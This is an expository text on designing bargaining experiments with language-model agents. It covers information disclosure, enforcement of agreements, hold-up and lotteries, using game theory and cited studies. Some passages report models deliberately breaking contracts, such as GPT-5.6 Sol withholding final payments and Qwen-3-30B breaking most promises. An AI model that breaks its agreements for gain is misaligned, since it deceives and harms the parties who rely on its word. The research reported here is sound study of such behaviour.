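The program that runs the game should therefore disclose B's true cost, which it already uses to calculate the payoffs. If any cell allows chat, every cell should, since talk affects the results whether or not it is truthful. When Liang and Xu restricted their agents to numerical offers, the buyer's share in games between copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%.

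### Some losses are nobody's mistake

According to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, no procedure can complete every worthwhile trade and no others if it must also give both sides an incentive to be honest, keep them willing to take part and run without outside money. The theorem assumes that one seller and one buyer bargain over one item. The seller knows its own cost and the buyer knows its own value, but each knows only the distribution of the other's figure. It also assumes that the two figures are independent, that each can fall anywhere within a continuous range, that the ranges overlap, and that both sides care only about their average gain.

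Making honesty profitable for both sides at once is difficult. One way is to charge the buyer the seller's cost and pay the seller the buyer's value, because then neither side can improve its price by lying. But if the cost is 40 and the value is 60, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 60, and someone else has to supply the missing 20. Other procedures also need outside money on average.

The unavoidable loss can be large. Erdogan and colleagues told their bargaining agents that the buyer's value and the seller's cost were each equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 100. Under those conditions, the procedure with the largest average gain, among those that meet the three requirements, completes a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 20. It misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so the loss is only 16% of the possible gains.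 Perfectly rational agents could therefore often fail to agree in such a game, and an experimenter who expected them to close every worthwhile deal would wrongly judge them incompetent.

The theorem doesn't cover the running example or the grocery games, because a deal is certain to be worthwhile in both. A and B both know that 50 points each is better than a fight, whatever B's cost, and a rule that imposed an even split would prevent every fight. Fights happen because A sets the terms and gambling gives A more points on average. The 40% breakdown rate is still no sign of a defect in A, but that is because A has an incentive to gamble, not because of the theorem.

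The theorem also doesn't imply that every missed trade is unavoidable. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* reports a tournament in which each of five models played buyer and seller against all five, over the same 600 items. OpenAI's o3 bargained hardest. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. Yet it had the highest deal rates where a worthwhile trade existed, at 95.6% as a seller and 98.0% as a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had the lowest deal rate, at 86.4%. If hard bargaining over private values explained all the missed trades, o3 should have missed more than Gemini did. Some of Gemini's failures probably had another cause, but we can't tell how many because the tournament had no games with revealed values.

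### Agents that know more also ask for more

Revealing values removes one reason for failure but can create another, because an agent that knows the other side's limit can demand terms right up to it. Erdogan and colleagues ran the most direct test of this with current models. They paired each of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI with copies of itself and varied only what the agents knew about one another.

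The experiments used three kinds of market, and full disclosure meant exact figures in all of them. In bargaining, a seller and a buyer haggled over one item, with a limit of two, four or six messages. There were 30 negotiations for each combination of model, message limit and level of disclosure. In trade, two agents swapped units of two goods, and coarse disclosure revealed each agent's order of preference to the other. In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time, and coarse disclosure revealed how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost.

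| Market and model | Measure | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, GPT-5.1, four messages | Agreement rate | 70% | 93.3% |
| | Evenness of agreed splits | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Bargaining, Grok 4.7, six messages | Agreement rate | 80% | 100% |
| | Evenness of agreed splits | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Trade, GPT-6 Sol | Share of possible gains | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade, Claude Sonnet 5 | Share of possible gains | 72.1% | 85.6% |
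| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | Share of possible gains | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | Share of possible gains | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The evenness score is 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)², where v is the buyer's value, c the seller's cost and p the price. It equals 1 when the two sides split the surplus equally and 0 when one side takes all of it. A score of 0.84 corresponds to a split of 70 to 30, and 0.24 to roughly 94 to 6. Full disclosure helped GPT-5.1 agents agree more often, but one side took nearly all the surplus.

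That side was usually the one that made the first offer. With only two messages, one agent names a price and the other accepts or refuses, as in the running example. GPT-5.1 sellers that moved first got 68.8% of the surplus under coarse disclosure and 97.3% under full disclosure, which is close to what theory predicts for an informed A. Longer talks made the split more even for several models, though not for Grok 4.7, but also gave agents more time to hold out. In the six-message games, GPT-5.1 pairs were still making offers at the last opportunity in 17 of 30 negotiations under full disclosure, compared with 5 of 30 under coarse disclosure. In 13 of those 17, the agent making the final offer demanded more than it had in its previous one.

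These tougher demands mostly changed how much each side got in the bargaining games, but they prevented trades in the auctions. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and a seller can supply it for 30. A buyer that knows the seller's cost may bid only 40, since the seller would still profit. A seller that knows the buyer's value may ask for 70, since the buyer would still gain. Because the bid is below the asking price and there is no second round, they don't trade and lose a possible gain of 50. With full disclosure, sellers asked for more above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. The submitted prices still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, and those pairs could have produced over 99% of the possible gains, but in too many of them the bid was below the asking price.

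Revealing exact values had mixed effects on trade. When GPT-6 Sol agents knew each other's exact values, they made more counteroffers that raised their own gain but lowered the total. In markets that gave the second agent more scope for this, its gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total while the first agent's fell by 22.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 agents used the exact values to find better swaps, and both sides benefited. With ten goods instead of two, good swaps were harder to find, and full disclosure worked better than coarse disclosure for nine of the ten models.

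An information switch should go from no disclosure to full disclosure, so these comparisons measure only part of its effect. Erdogan and colleagues plot the no-disclosure results, including a breakdown by market type in an appendix, but most of the numbers they state compare coarse with full disclosure. In bargaining, agents at the coarse level already know that a profitable price exists, which removes the uncertainty that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem depends on. The step from none to coarse could therefore matter more than the step from coarse to full.

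The few figures reported for no disclosure suggest that talk can make up for some of the missing information. In a small set of trade markets, extending the conversation from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's gains by 30.6 percentage points with no disclosure but by only 2.8 with full disclosure. Claude Sonnet 5 agents also tried to accept a loss-making price in 8 of 90 bargaining games with no disclosure and in none with full disclosure, so exact figures may help an agent avoid arithmetic errors as well as judge the other side's values.

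The bargaining results have two further weaknesses. First, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose by only seven games, from 21 to 28 out of 30, and the confidence intervals reflect variation between markets, not variation when a model plays the same market again. Second, the printed prompts leave it unclear what the agents know about each other's information. The auction prompt states that everyone sees the exact figures. The bargaining prompt lists both figures without mentioning what the other side sees, and when only one agent received them, the other didn't know that it had. Some of the difference between levels could come from that uncertainty.

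### When revealing values changes nothing

Disclosure may prevent some breakdowns and cause others, so the breakdown rate can stay the same even if private information was causing some of the original breakdowns.

Suppose that, in the running example, A doesn't play like a rational gambler. When it doesn't know B's cost, it offers an even split in three-quarters of games and 10 points in the rest. When it knows the cost, it always offers 45 to a low-cost B and 10 to a high-cost B. Suppose also that a high-cost B resents an offer of 10 and fights one time in five, even though it would do no better by fighting. A should still offer 10, because that yields 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 points on average, compared with 50 from an even split.

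| | Cost private | Cost revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Games with a fight after an offer that was too low | 10% | 0% |
| Games with a fight after an offer that was high enough | 3% | 12% |
| All games with a fight | 13% | 12% |
| Average points wasted per game | 4.3 | 7.2 |

Disclosure hardly changed the overall breakdown rate, even though A's ignorance had caused 10 of the original 13 percentage points, because it replaced those fights with fights over harsh offers. It also raised the average loss, since a fight with a high-cost B wastes 60 points rather than 25.

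The experimenter can detect this by comparing the best offer made with the outcome reached. The running example has only one offer, so the experimenter only needs to record whether it was at least as good for B as fighting. In games with several offers, Erdogan and colleagues score the best feasible offer that anyone made and subtract the score of the final outcome. For Grok 4.7 in six-message bargaining, full disclosure raised the best offer's score from 0.79 to 0.97, but the average outcome, counting failed negotiations as zero, fell from 0.71 to 0.17. The agents had found nearly equal splits and then settled for very unequal ones. If the best offer had also been poor, the agents' problem would have been finding a good deal rather than agreeing to it.

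A coarse level of disclosure also helps. In the running example, the program could show both players a report of B's cost that is correct four times in five. Confirming only that a profitable deal exists would add nothing there, because both players can already work that out. Rational players would respond strongly to the report. A low offer is worth the risk only if A thinks the chance of a high cost is above 5/12, or about 42%. After a report of 5, that chance is 27%, so A offers 45. After a report of 40, it is 86%, so A offers 10, and a fight follows only if B's cost is really 5. B has a low cost and the report is wrong in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of games.

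The predicted breakdown rates are therefore 40% with no disclosure, 8% with the imperfect report and zero with the exact cost. If the observed rate falls with the imperfect report but rises again with the exact cost, the extra precision is probably making A's demands harsher. The imperfect report could also cause this problem, because a report of 40 already leads A to offer only 10.

When both sides have private values, the experimenter can reveal them to one side at a time. In Erdogan and colleagues' two-message games, giving exact figures to the seller alone, instead of coarse disclosure, increased the seller's gains in all ten models when the seller made the offer. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's gains were unchanged or lower in nine of the ten. The buyer lost the coarse assurance at the same time, which may have affected the comparison, but the results suggest that exact information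 is most useful to the side making the offer. If breakdowns fall when only the proposer learns the other side's value, the proposer's ignorance is the likely cause. If they fall when only the responder learns the other side's value, the responder may have been refusing good offers in the hope of better ones.

Another variation gives the exact values to a mediator and keeps them from the negotiators. In a smaller test with four models, Erdogan and colleagues had another copy of the model propose a trade to maximise the total gain, and both sides could accept or reject it. Mediation worked best with full information and came close to the maximum, whereas direct negotiation in the same markets went better under coarse disclosure. The mediator had a different objective and procedure, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of who holds the information. But it shows that such agents could find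 and accept nearly the best trades in markets where direct bargaining with full information fell short.

Some failures can remain even when both sides know every value and know that the other knows. *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty* (Friedenberg, 2019) shows that rational bargainers who have no uncertainty about payoffs may still delay agreement if they are unsure how the other side would respond to a surprise move. An agent might turn down a fair offer because it is optimistic about what a refusal will bring. Disclosing B's cost does not correct this optimism, so in games with several rounds, a breakdown that persists after the information switch may still come from one agent's wrong expectations about what the other will do.

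## Making agreements binding

Once A knows B's cost, it knows what to offer, but B still has no reason to believe A will pay. In the baseline, A can rewrite its terms after becoming stronger. With the enforcement switch on, the program running the game carries out A's original offer, even if A would by then prefer different terms.

### What rational players would do

Suppose the other two switches are already on, so A knows B's cost and can pay B to give up the prize. After the shift, a fight is worth only 5 points to a low-cost B and −30 to a high-cost B, so A can avoid one by paying B much less than before.

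| | B's cost is 5 | B's cost is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that makes B willing to wait | 45 | 10 |
| Payment that B would still accept after the shift | 5 | 0 |
| A's gain from rewriting its offer | 40 | 10 |

A rational B foresees this, so it fights at once whatever A has promised, as in the baseline. Every game breaks down, at an average loss of 46 points. If the program enforces A's first offer, A offers 45 or 10, B waits, and no game breaks down.

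Enforcement raises A's average payoff from 30 to 76 points and leaves B's at 24, so the whole gain goes to A, the agent that loses its freedom to rewrite the deal. If the agents could choose whether to play with enforcement, a rational A would give up as much as 46 points for it. The experimenter should still decide when enforcement applies, because an A that didn't see its value might turn it down.

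### When there is something to enforce

A promise needs enforcement only if someone would later gain by breaking it. In the running example, A would gain because its strength rises. The same problem arises when one side does its part first, like the agent that hands over its company's test data before it gets paid, or when one side makes an investment that it can't recover.

Many bargaining games for language models have none of these features. In the grocery games of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the software completed a trade as soon as the buyer's bid reached the asking price. Liang and Xu calculated profits directly from the agreed contract. No agent in either study could break a deal, so every deal was already binding. Adding "this agreement is binding" to those prompts could therefore change the results only through its wording.

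Before running any games, the experimenter should work out each side's best move after each possible deal if the deal isn't binding. If both sides would keep the deal anyway, turning enforcement on can't reveal a commitment problem. Even a strong temptation to break a deal may not matter. In the version of Abbink and colleagues' game where fighting cost 9 tokens, the rising player was free to break its promise, but the declining player didn't need that promise.

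### Investments that the other side can exploit

Suppose a seller can adapt a machine for one buyer at a cost of $8,000. The adaptation raises the machine's value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 and is useless to anyone else. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer $1,000 for the machine. The seller accepts because refusing would leave it with nothing, and it loses $7,000. A seller that expects this doesn't adapt the machine, and the two sides miss out on a net gain of $4,000. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

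Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, tested which contracts solve the hold-up problem. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played buyers and sellers in 96 business scenarios, with either the amounts above or triple those amounts. In each game, both sides decided whether to take part or sign the contract, the seller decided whether to adapt, and the buyer saw the seller's decision. The game had five versions, each with different rules for the sale that followed. Four versions came from an experiment with people, Hoppe and Schmitz's *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (2011), and the table compares how often sellers adapted in the two studies.

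| Version | After the seller's decision | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | The buyer offers a price, which the seller accepts or rejects | 41.5% | 0 of 288 |
| Reference price | As above, but the rules mention $15,000 as a common price that binds no one | Not tested | 0 of 288 |
| Fixed price | The sale takes place at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0 of 288 |
| Option without renegotiation | The buyer may buy at $15,000; otherwise no sale can ever take place | 90.9% | 288 of 288 |
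| Renegotiable option | The buyer may buy at $15,000 or offer its own price | 67.2% | 0 of 288 |

If the option rules out renegotiation, the buyer will pay $15,000 for a machine worth $22,000 but not for one worth $10,000. Adapting therefore earns the seller $7,000, and not adapting earns it nothing. If the option can be renegotiated, the buyer can ignore the agreed price and offer $1,000, just as it could without a contract. Agents playing the seller adapted in every game where the option ruled out renegotiation, and in none of the 864 games with no contract, a reference price or a renegotiable option.

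The deal rate would not have shown any of this, because every game in those four versions ended in a sale. A sale gives the pair $10,000 to share if the machine is unadapted and $14,000, after the cost of adapting, if it is adapted.

The fixed-price version shows that an experimenter can make the wrong term binding. The seller would get $15,000 whether or not it adapted, so it would save $8,000 by not adapting, and the buyer would pay $15,000 for a machine worth $10,000. Every buyer refused to sign, so each pair earned nothing, which was worse than having no contract.

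#### Ruling out renegotiation

Using the renegotiable option as the enforcement switch would be a mistake with both agents and people. With agents, the switch would change nothing, and the experimenter might conclude that commitment wasn't the problem, even though the stricter option raised investment from 0 to 100%. With people, the switch would raise investment by about 26 percentage points, and the experimenter might credit enforcement, even though the buyer could still set the price.

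Renegotiation is hard to exclude because both sides may want it. If the seller hasn't adapted and the option has lapsed, the buyer still values the machine at $10,000 and the seller has no other use for it. Both would gain from a sale at $5,000, but the seller adapts only because it believes the rules forbid such a sale. In the running example, the prompt should state that nobody can change A's offer later, even if both players agree.

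#### Naming terms without binding anyone

Hoppe and Schmitz attributed the increase among people to the contract's role as a reference point for what each side felt entitled to. Yao and colleagues note that concern for the other side's payoff can't explain the increase, since standard models of such concern predict the same investment with a renegotiable option as with no contract.

The reference-price version tests whether naming a price is enough to change what agents do. It had no effect on these two models, but it might affect other models or human players. A stricter control would have both sides sign terms after being told that nothing will enforce them, because a signature may influence agents more than a reference price does. The running example is already close to this control, since A names its terms in every game and the switch changes only whether A can rewrite them.

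#### Would the other side really break its word?

No seller adapted the machine without a contract or with the renegotiable option, so those games gave no evidence of how buyers would treat a seller who did. Yao and colleagues therefore gave fresh buyers the same prompts and told half of them that the seller had adapted. No buyer used the renegotiable option, and every one offered $1,000 or less for the adapted machine, even in the scenarios with tripled amounts, where it was worth $66,000, so the sellers had been right not to invest.

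The running example needs the same check, because enforcement would prevent the fights whether or not B was right to distrust A. A rational B always fights in the baseline, so A never gets the chance to change its offer. The experimenter can instead tell fresh copies of A that they offered 45 points and that B waited, then ask whether they will keep or change the offer. If most would keep it, B's distrust was mistaken.

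#### How far the result reaches

The agents' behaviour didn't depend on an instruction to maximise profit. In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues removed that instruction and stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding. Sellers still adapted in every game with the strict option and in none with the renegotiable option or no contract. The researchers also changed the payoffs to check that sellers weren't adapting whenever they had an option.

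The comparison with people is less reliable because the human subjects came from a different study with its own interface and incentives. The agent games all involved just two models and were variations on one short game with a clear solution. Strong models can find that solution, but weaker models may not, and the result may not hold for longer contracts.

Changing who sets the price can also prevent hold-up. When Yao and colleagues made the buyer the investor and let it set the price, both models chose the most profitable level of investment every time, but they invested nothing when a program acting for the seller set the price. An experimenter who turns on enforcement must therefore keep the same side setting the price.

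### Ways to enforce a deal

The simplest method is to freeze the terms. In the running example, the program stops A from rewriting its offer, and no agent has to interpret anything. But frozen terms work only if A has no other way to break the deal. Suppose the rules also let A start a fight after the shift, and that fight is worth 70 points to A. A keeps only 55 points under a deal with a low-cost B, so it would attack, and a low-cost B that foresaw this would fight at once. A high-cost B could still trust A, because A keeps 90 points under that deal. Overall, 40% of games would still break down with the switch on.

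With a penalty, A can still rewrite the offer but loses points if it does, so the penalty has to exceed what A would gain. If the penalty is 25 points, A will keep its word to a high-cost B, since breaking it would save only 10, but not to a low-cost B, since breaking it would save 40. Again, 40% of games break down, all of them against a low-cost B. Private information alone causes the same pattern, so an experimenter who set the penalty too low could easily blame the wrong obstacle.

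Automatic transfers suit agreements with several steps. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two agents cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. To move onto a square, an agent must give up a chip of that square's colour. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal squares. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points, plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing.

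Under the basic rules, an agent can promise to supply the chips for some of its partner's later moves in return for the same favour, but it can later refuse. In one version, the agents first agreed which squares each would supply chips for. A separate model, Qwen-3-235B, turned the agreement into a list that both agents had to accept, and the software then moved the chips automatically.

Such a contract can only enforce what the agents wrote down, and they often wrote too little or got it wrong. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, their contracts covered about 1.3 squares per agent. In one printed negotiation, a GPT-4.1 agent offered a red chip for a blue square. An agent that couldn't supply a promised chip scored zero. An experimenter would have to check whether later failures came from distrust or from badly drafted contracts.

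The remaining method is to keep the agreement as ordinary text and have a judge model apply it. Before each move, Wyse and colleagues' judge read the whole negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered the move. Of 1,155 moves it approved, it got three wrong, each time by confusing one square with another nearby. This check covered only approved moves, so it doesn't measure how often the judge refused a move that the agents had agreed on. With vaguer agreements, the agents might also be unable to predict the judge's decisions, and so would still have a reason to distrust the deal.

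### What contracts changed in the trading game

Wyse and colleagues ran six models, each against a copy of itself, on 80 boards. On 20 boards, each agent could finish alone. On another 20, neither could finish without the other, and on the remaining 40, only one needed help. The researchers told every agent in its prompt that it was selfish and cared only about its own score. Besides the list of squares and the text contract, they tested a points contract, under which an agent that reached the goal gave its partner an agreed share of its points.

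| Average over all boards and models | Promises only | Points contract | List of squares | Text contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best possible joint reward | 77% | 78% | 89% | 75% |
| Games in which both finished | 60% | 62% | 79% | 57% |
| Promises broken | 32% | 30% | 29% | 33% |

The list of squares clearly helped, but it hardly changed the rate of broken promises. That rate covers only the promises that agents still made on top of the contract, and they made 38% fewer of them. The agents did not become more reliable, but fewer of the important transfers depended on their reliability. An experimenter who judged this switch by the rate of broken promises would miss most of its effect.

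The effect also depended on the kind of board. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games with promises only, 79% with the list and 46% with the text contract. On boards where only one agent needed help, the list raised that agent's reward by 68% and made no significant difference to the other's. Both agents did better than they could have alone in 6% of pairs on those boards with the list, and in none with promises only.

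For three of the models, Wyse and colleagues also give the average score per agent on the boards where each needed the other. The maximum is 70.

| Model | Promises only | Points contract | List of squares | Text contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 46.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 5.8 | 9.2 | 50.0 | 42.5 |

Haiku 4.5 broke only 1% of its promises across all the boards, so enforcement could prevent few breaches, and the list of squares slightly lowered its score. Qwen-3-30B broke 94% of its promises and gained a lot from either form of enforcement. An average over models would hide both results and could even suggest a moderate commitment problem that none of the models has.

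The problem is clearer when different models are paired. When Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With the list of squares, Qwen averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5. When GPT-4.1 moved first with promises only, it scored nothing, mainly because Qwen turned down trades that would have helped them both. That failure looks more like poor judgement than a lack of trust, although the list of squares largely fixed it too.

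The points contract is a poor test of enforcement because it pays an agent for helping its partner finish, so it works partly as a side payment. On boards where one agent controlled the squares next to the goal, that agent could finish first and then refuse to help. The points contract reduced such refusals from 30% to 21%, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of being certain to receive it.

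### Separating enforcement from talk and written terms

Unlike the agents with only promises, the agents with contracts had up to eight extra turns of negotiation before the game began and a written agreement they could consult later. Either difference could have changed the results without enforcement. In Abbink and colleagues' experiment, two minutes of free chat reduced fighting by more than binding offers did.

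The other version of Wyse and colleagues' game helps separate these effects. Agents in that version swapped chips immediately, so they had no chance to break a promise. The list of squares raised their joint reward only from 81% to 84% of the maximum, compared with a rise from 77% to 89% in the version with promises. Both versions included the extra negotiation and the written list, so most of the larger gain probably came from enforcement. This is only indirect evidence, because the two versions also differ in how agents trade.

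The text contract shows that a written record can do harm. It covered about as many squares as the list, but agents with the contract proposed only 1.4 further exchanges per game, compared with 3.0 with the list. When they declined to trade, 94% cited the contract as a reason, compared with 74% with the list, even though the contract usually covered too few squares to get both agents to the goal. An experimenter who tested only the text contract would have seen worse bargaining with enforcement on, but the real cause would have been the agents' overconfidence in an incomplete agreement.

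A study that needs an extra negotiation stage should therefore add its parts one at a time:

| Version | Extra negotiation | Written terms | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The difference in results between versions 3 and 4 is the effect of enforcement. In version 3, both agents should know that the written terms are not binding. If the budget allows for only two versions, they should be 3 and 4.

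The running example needs no extra stage because A makes its offer in every game. With the switch off, both prompts can include "A may change this offer after the shift. Both players see this sentence." With it on, they can include "The program will carry out this offer, and nobody can change it. Both players see this sentence." A has one fewer decision to make when its offer is binding, so when A would otherwise make that decision, the program can show A the offer again and ask for confirmation that A has read it. This keeps the number of turns the same in both versions.

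### Agents that sign contracts and then break them

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when nothing enforces a contract. In their main setting, a customer orders meals from a caterer for 11 weeks, with payments in odd weeks and deliveries in even ones. To measure breaches separately from negotiation, they gave language models 180 ready-made contracts. The other side was a program that kept to the contract until it detected a breach by the model. The table shows how often each model was the first to break the contract.

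| Model | As customer | As supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically waited for the last delivery and then withheld the final payment. Its average result was worth 366, compared with 344 for a program that honoured the contract in the same position. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't make the models more reliable.

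Enforcement can't prevent all of these breaches, because some weren't deliberate. Claude Opus 5.5 read the agents' reasoning and judged that 94% of the customers' breaches were deliberate, but only 56% of the suppliers'. In most of the suppliers' other breaches, the supplier had intended to deliver but ran short of ingredients or money. A supplier without ingredients would fail to deliver under a binding contract too, and a penalty would only make the failure more expensive. The percentages are rough, since one model labelled each case once and many of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches had no usable reasoning.

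Sajja and colleagues then tested adding a single instruction to the prompt. One instruction told the agent to avoid breaking the contract unless the other side had already done so. Another told it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts if it breached this one. Such instructions cut the rate of first breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models also earned less, especially as suppliers, where they did clearly worse than the program that honoured its contracts. The agents never played again, so the second instruction tested only what happens when agents are told the game is repeated. Real repeated play might have a different effect.

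It would be a mistake to switch on enforcement by telling A to keep its word. A's goal would no longer be to maximise its points, so the payoff table would no longer describe its preferences. B also decides whether to fight before A decides whether to pay, so B will still fight unless it knows about the instruction and trusts it.

When Sajja and colleagues had models negotiate their own contracts, the models reached agreement in 159 of 162 cases, although nothing enforced the terms. They may not have anticipated one another's breaches. A commitment problem prevents a deal only if someone foresees the breach; otherwise the deal goes ahead and one side loses out later.

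The same thing could happen in the running example. Suppose B trusts A and waits, A cuts its payment, and B accepts what is left. No game ends in a fight, so the breakdown rate is zero with or without enforcement. Yet A has broken every promise, and enforcement would raise B's average payoff from 2 points to 24. The experimenter should therefore record how often A rewrites its offer and B's payoff, as well as how often they fight.

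## Allowing side payments and lotteries

When the prize must go whole to one side, A has no offer that both sides prefer to fighting, even if it knows B's cost and can't go back on its word. If A claims the prize, B gets 0 points, so a rational B refuses and fights at once, which is worth 45 or 10 points to it depending on its cost. If A gives B the prize, A gets 0 points when fighting is worth 30, so a rational A won't make that offer. Every game therefore ends in a fight, and the fights waste 46 points on average.

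The divisibility switch lets A compensate B. With side payments, A can take the prize and pay B 45 points if B's cost is 5, or 10 points if it is 40. With a lottery, A can propose that the program draw for the prize, giving B a 45% chance of winning if its cost is 5, or 10% if it is 40. Under both methods, a low-cost B gets 45 points on average and a high-cost B gets 10, so B accepts and no game breaks down. A's average payoff rises from 30 to 76, and B's stays at 24.

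### What each method takes for granted

A side payment needs a currency that both sides value. The running example has one, because the prompt instructs both agents to maximise points and sets the prize's value at 100 points. A more realistic prompt may not provide one. Suppose one agent's client needs a database tonight and the other agent can offer only dollars. Unless the prompt gives a dollar value for a night's access, the experimenter can't tell whether the agent refused a payment because it was too small or because the agent didn't treat money as a substitute for access.

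The payer must also have enough of the currency. If A had only 30 points to spend, it could pay the 10 points needed for a high-cost B but not the 45 needed for a low-cost B, and 40% of games would still break down. Private information produces the same pattern, and so does a penalty too small to make A keep its promise. The simplest remedy is to subtract the payment from A's final score, so that A can pay out of the value of the prize.

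A lottery needs no currency, but both sides have to trust the draw. The program should therefore run the draw, and both prompts should describe it in the same words: "The program will draw a whole number from 1 to 100. B gets the prize if the number is 45 or lower. Both players see this sentence."

A lottery also requires players to tolerate risk. A 45% chance of getting 100 points is worth 45 points on average, but in any one game B gets either all 100 or nothing. Fighting is also a gamble, since a low-cost B ends up with 95 points or loses 5. A cautious B could prefer either gamble, depending on how it weighs gains against losses. To reduce this problem, the prompt can ask agents in every cell to maximise their average payoff over many games.

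A 50% draw is a useful check because it has the same odds as the fight. A low-cost B gets 5 points more from the draw than from the fight, whether it wins (100 instead of 95) or loses (0 instead of −5). If an agent refuses the draw when the result is sure to stand, dislike of risk can't be the reason.

### Is indivisibility really a commitment problem?

The same comparison led Robert Powell to conclude that indivisibility isn't a separate obstacle to agreement. *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that a fight over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, because each side wins the whole prize with some probability. But fighting also destroys part of the prize's value. If A wins with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction d of the value, the fight is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A lottery with the same odds and no fighting is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, which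 is more for both. So both sides always prefer some agreement to fighting, even when nobody can split the prize.

The argument holds whatever the two sides feel about risk, because the lottery and the fight give each side the same chance of winning and only the fight has a cost. Fearon assumed that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Powell doesn't need that assumption, but he does assume full information, so that both sides agree on the odds.

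Something else must therefore stop the parties from settling by lot, and Powell argues that they can't commit to the result. After the draw, the loser has nothing and can still fight. Powell compares the draw to arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court anyway. He recognizes two rational explanations for war, private information and commitment problems, and treats indivisibility as a case of the second.

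In the running example, every game still breaks down if A and B draw lots but nothing binds them to the result. Suppose they draw at even odds before B decides whether to fight. If B loses, it fights, because fighting gets it 45 or 10 points and accepting the loss gets it none. If B wins, it also fights at once, because it expects A to claim the prize back after the shift in strength.

The program should make the draw after B's last decision, when it hands over the prize. Even with the enforcement switch on, which stops A from rewriting its terms, B can still fight after the shift. If the program makes the draw before B makes that choice, a low-cost B that loses will get nothing unless it fights, and a late fight is worth 5 points on average. It will therefore fight, and this alone will cause more than a fifth of all games to break down.

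Fearon's view was closer to Powell's than the usual list of three explanations suggests. The article's abstract lists "essentially just two mechanisms" and leaves out indivisibility. In the body, Fearon suspects that domestic politics, rather than the nature of the dispute, often keeps leaders from creating a compromise. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Nationalism later made such trades harder for leaders to defend at home. The Franco-Prussian war grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon doubts that anyone suggested letting the two candidates take turns, which would have broken too many conventions to work.

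Other political scientists give indivisibility more weight. Powell discusses Hassner, who argues that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and Goddard, who argues that territory can come to seem indivisible because of how the parties justify their claims while bargaining. Powell replies that such beliefs may make the parties bargain harder, but that there is still a lottery both would prefer to fighting.

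His reply assumes that the parties care only about who gets the prize and what the process costs. Someone who thinks it wrong to decide who gets a holy site by coin toss might prefer to fight for it, even with the same chance of winning. An AI agent might pick up a similar attitude from its training data or its client's instructions, so it is worth checking whether agents reject lotteries but accept payments of the same average value.

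Experimenters can control enforcement separately from payments and lotteries, so they don't have to settle what to call the obstacle. With full information, rational players in the running example fight in every game if the rules allow payments and lotteries but don't enforce A's offer, or if the rules enforce the offer but forbid payments and lotteries. Powell could still call the second case a commitment problem, since parties that were free to bind themselves to anything could bind themselves to a lottery. But an experimenter who added enforcement and payments together wouldn't know whether both were necessary.

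### Losers who accepted a coin toss

If people behaved exactly as Powell's reasoning predicts, a lottery without enforcement would never prevent a fight. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) tested such a lottery with 198 students. Pairs competed for an indivisible prize of 100 francs, worth one dollar. A fair coin toss picked a winner, and each player then chose whether to accept the result. If both accepted, the winner took the prize and the loser got nothing. If either refused, they fought in a contest where both spent as many francs as they liked, and each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending.

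In equilibrium, each player spends 25 francs on the contest and has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 50 − 25 = 25 francs. The loser of the toss should therefore always refuse. In fact, most losers agreed:

| | Compulsory toss, free | Optional toss, free | Optional toss, 5 francs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the pair held a toss | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers of the toss who agreed | 58% | 61% | 78% |
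| Rounds settled without a fight | 54% | 41% | 20% |

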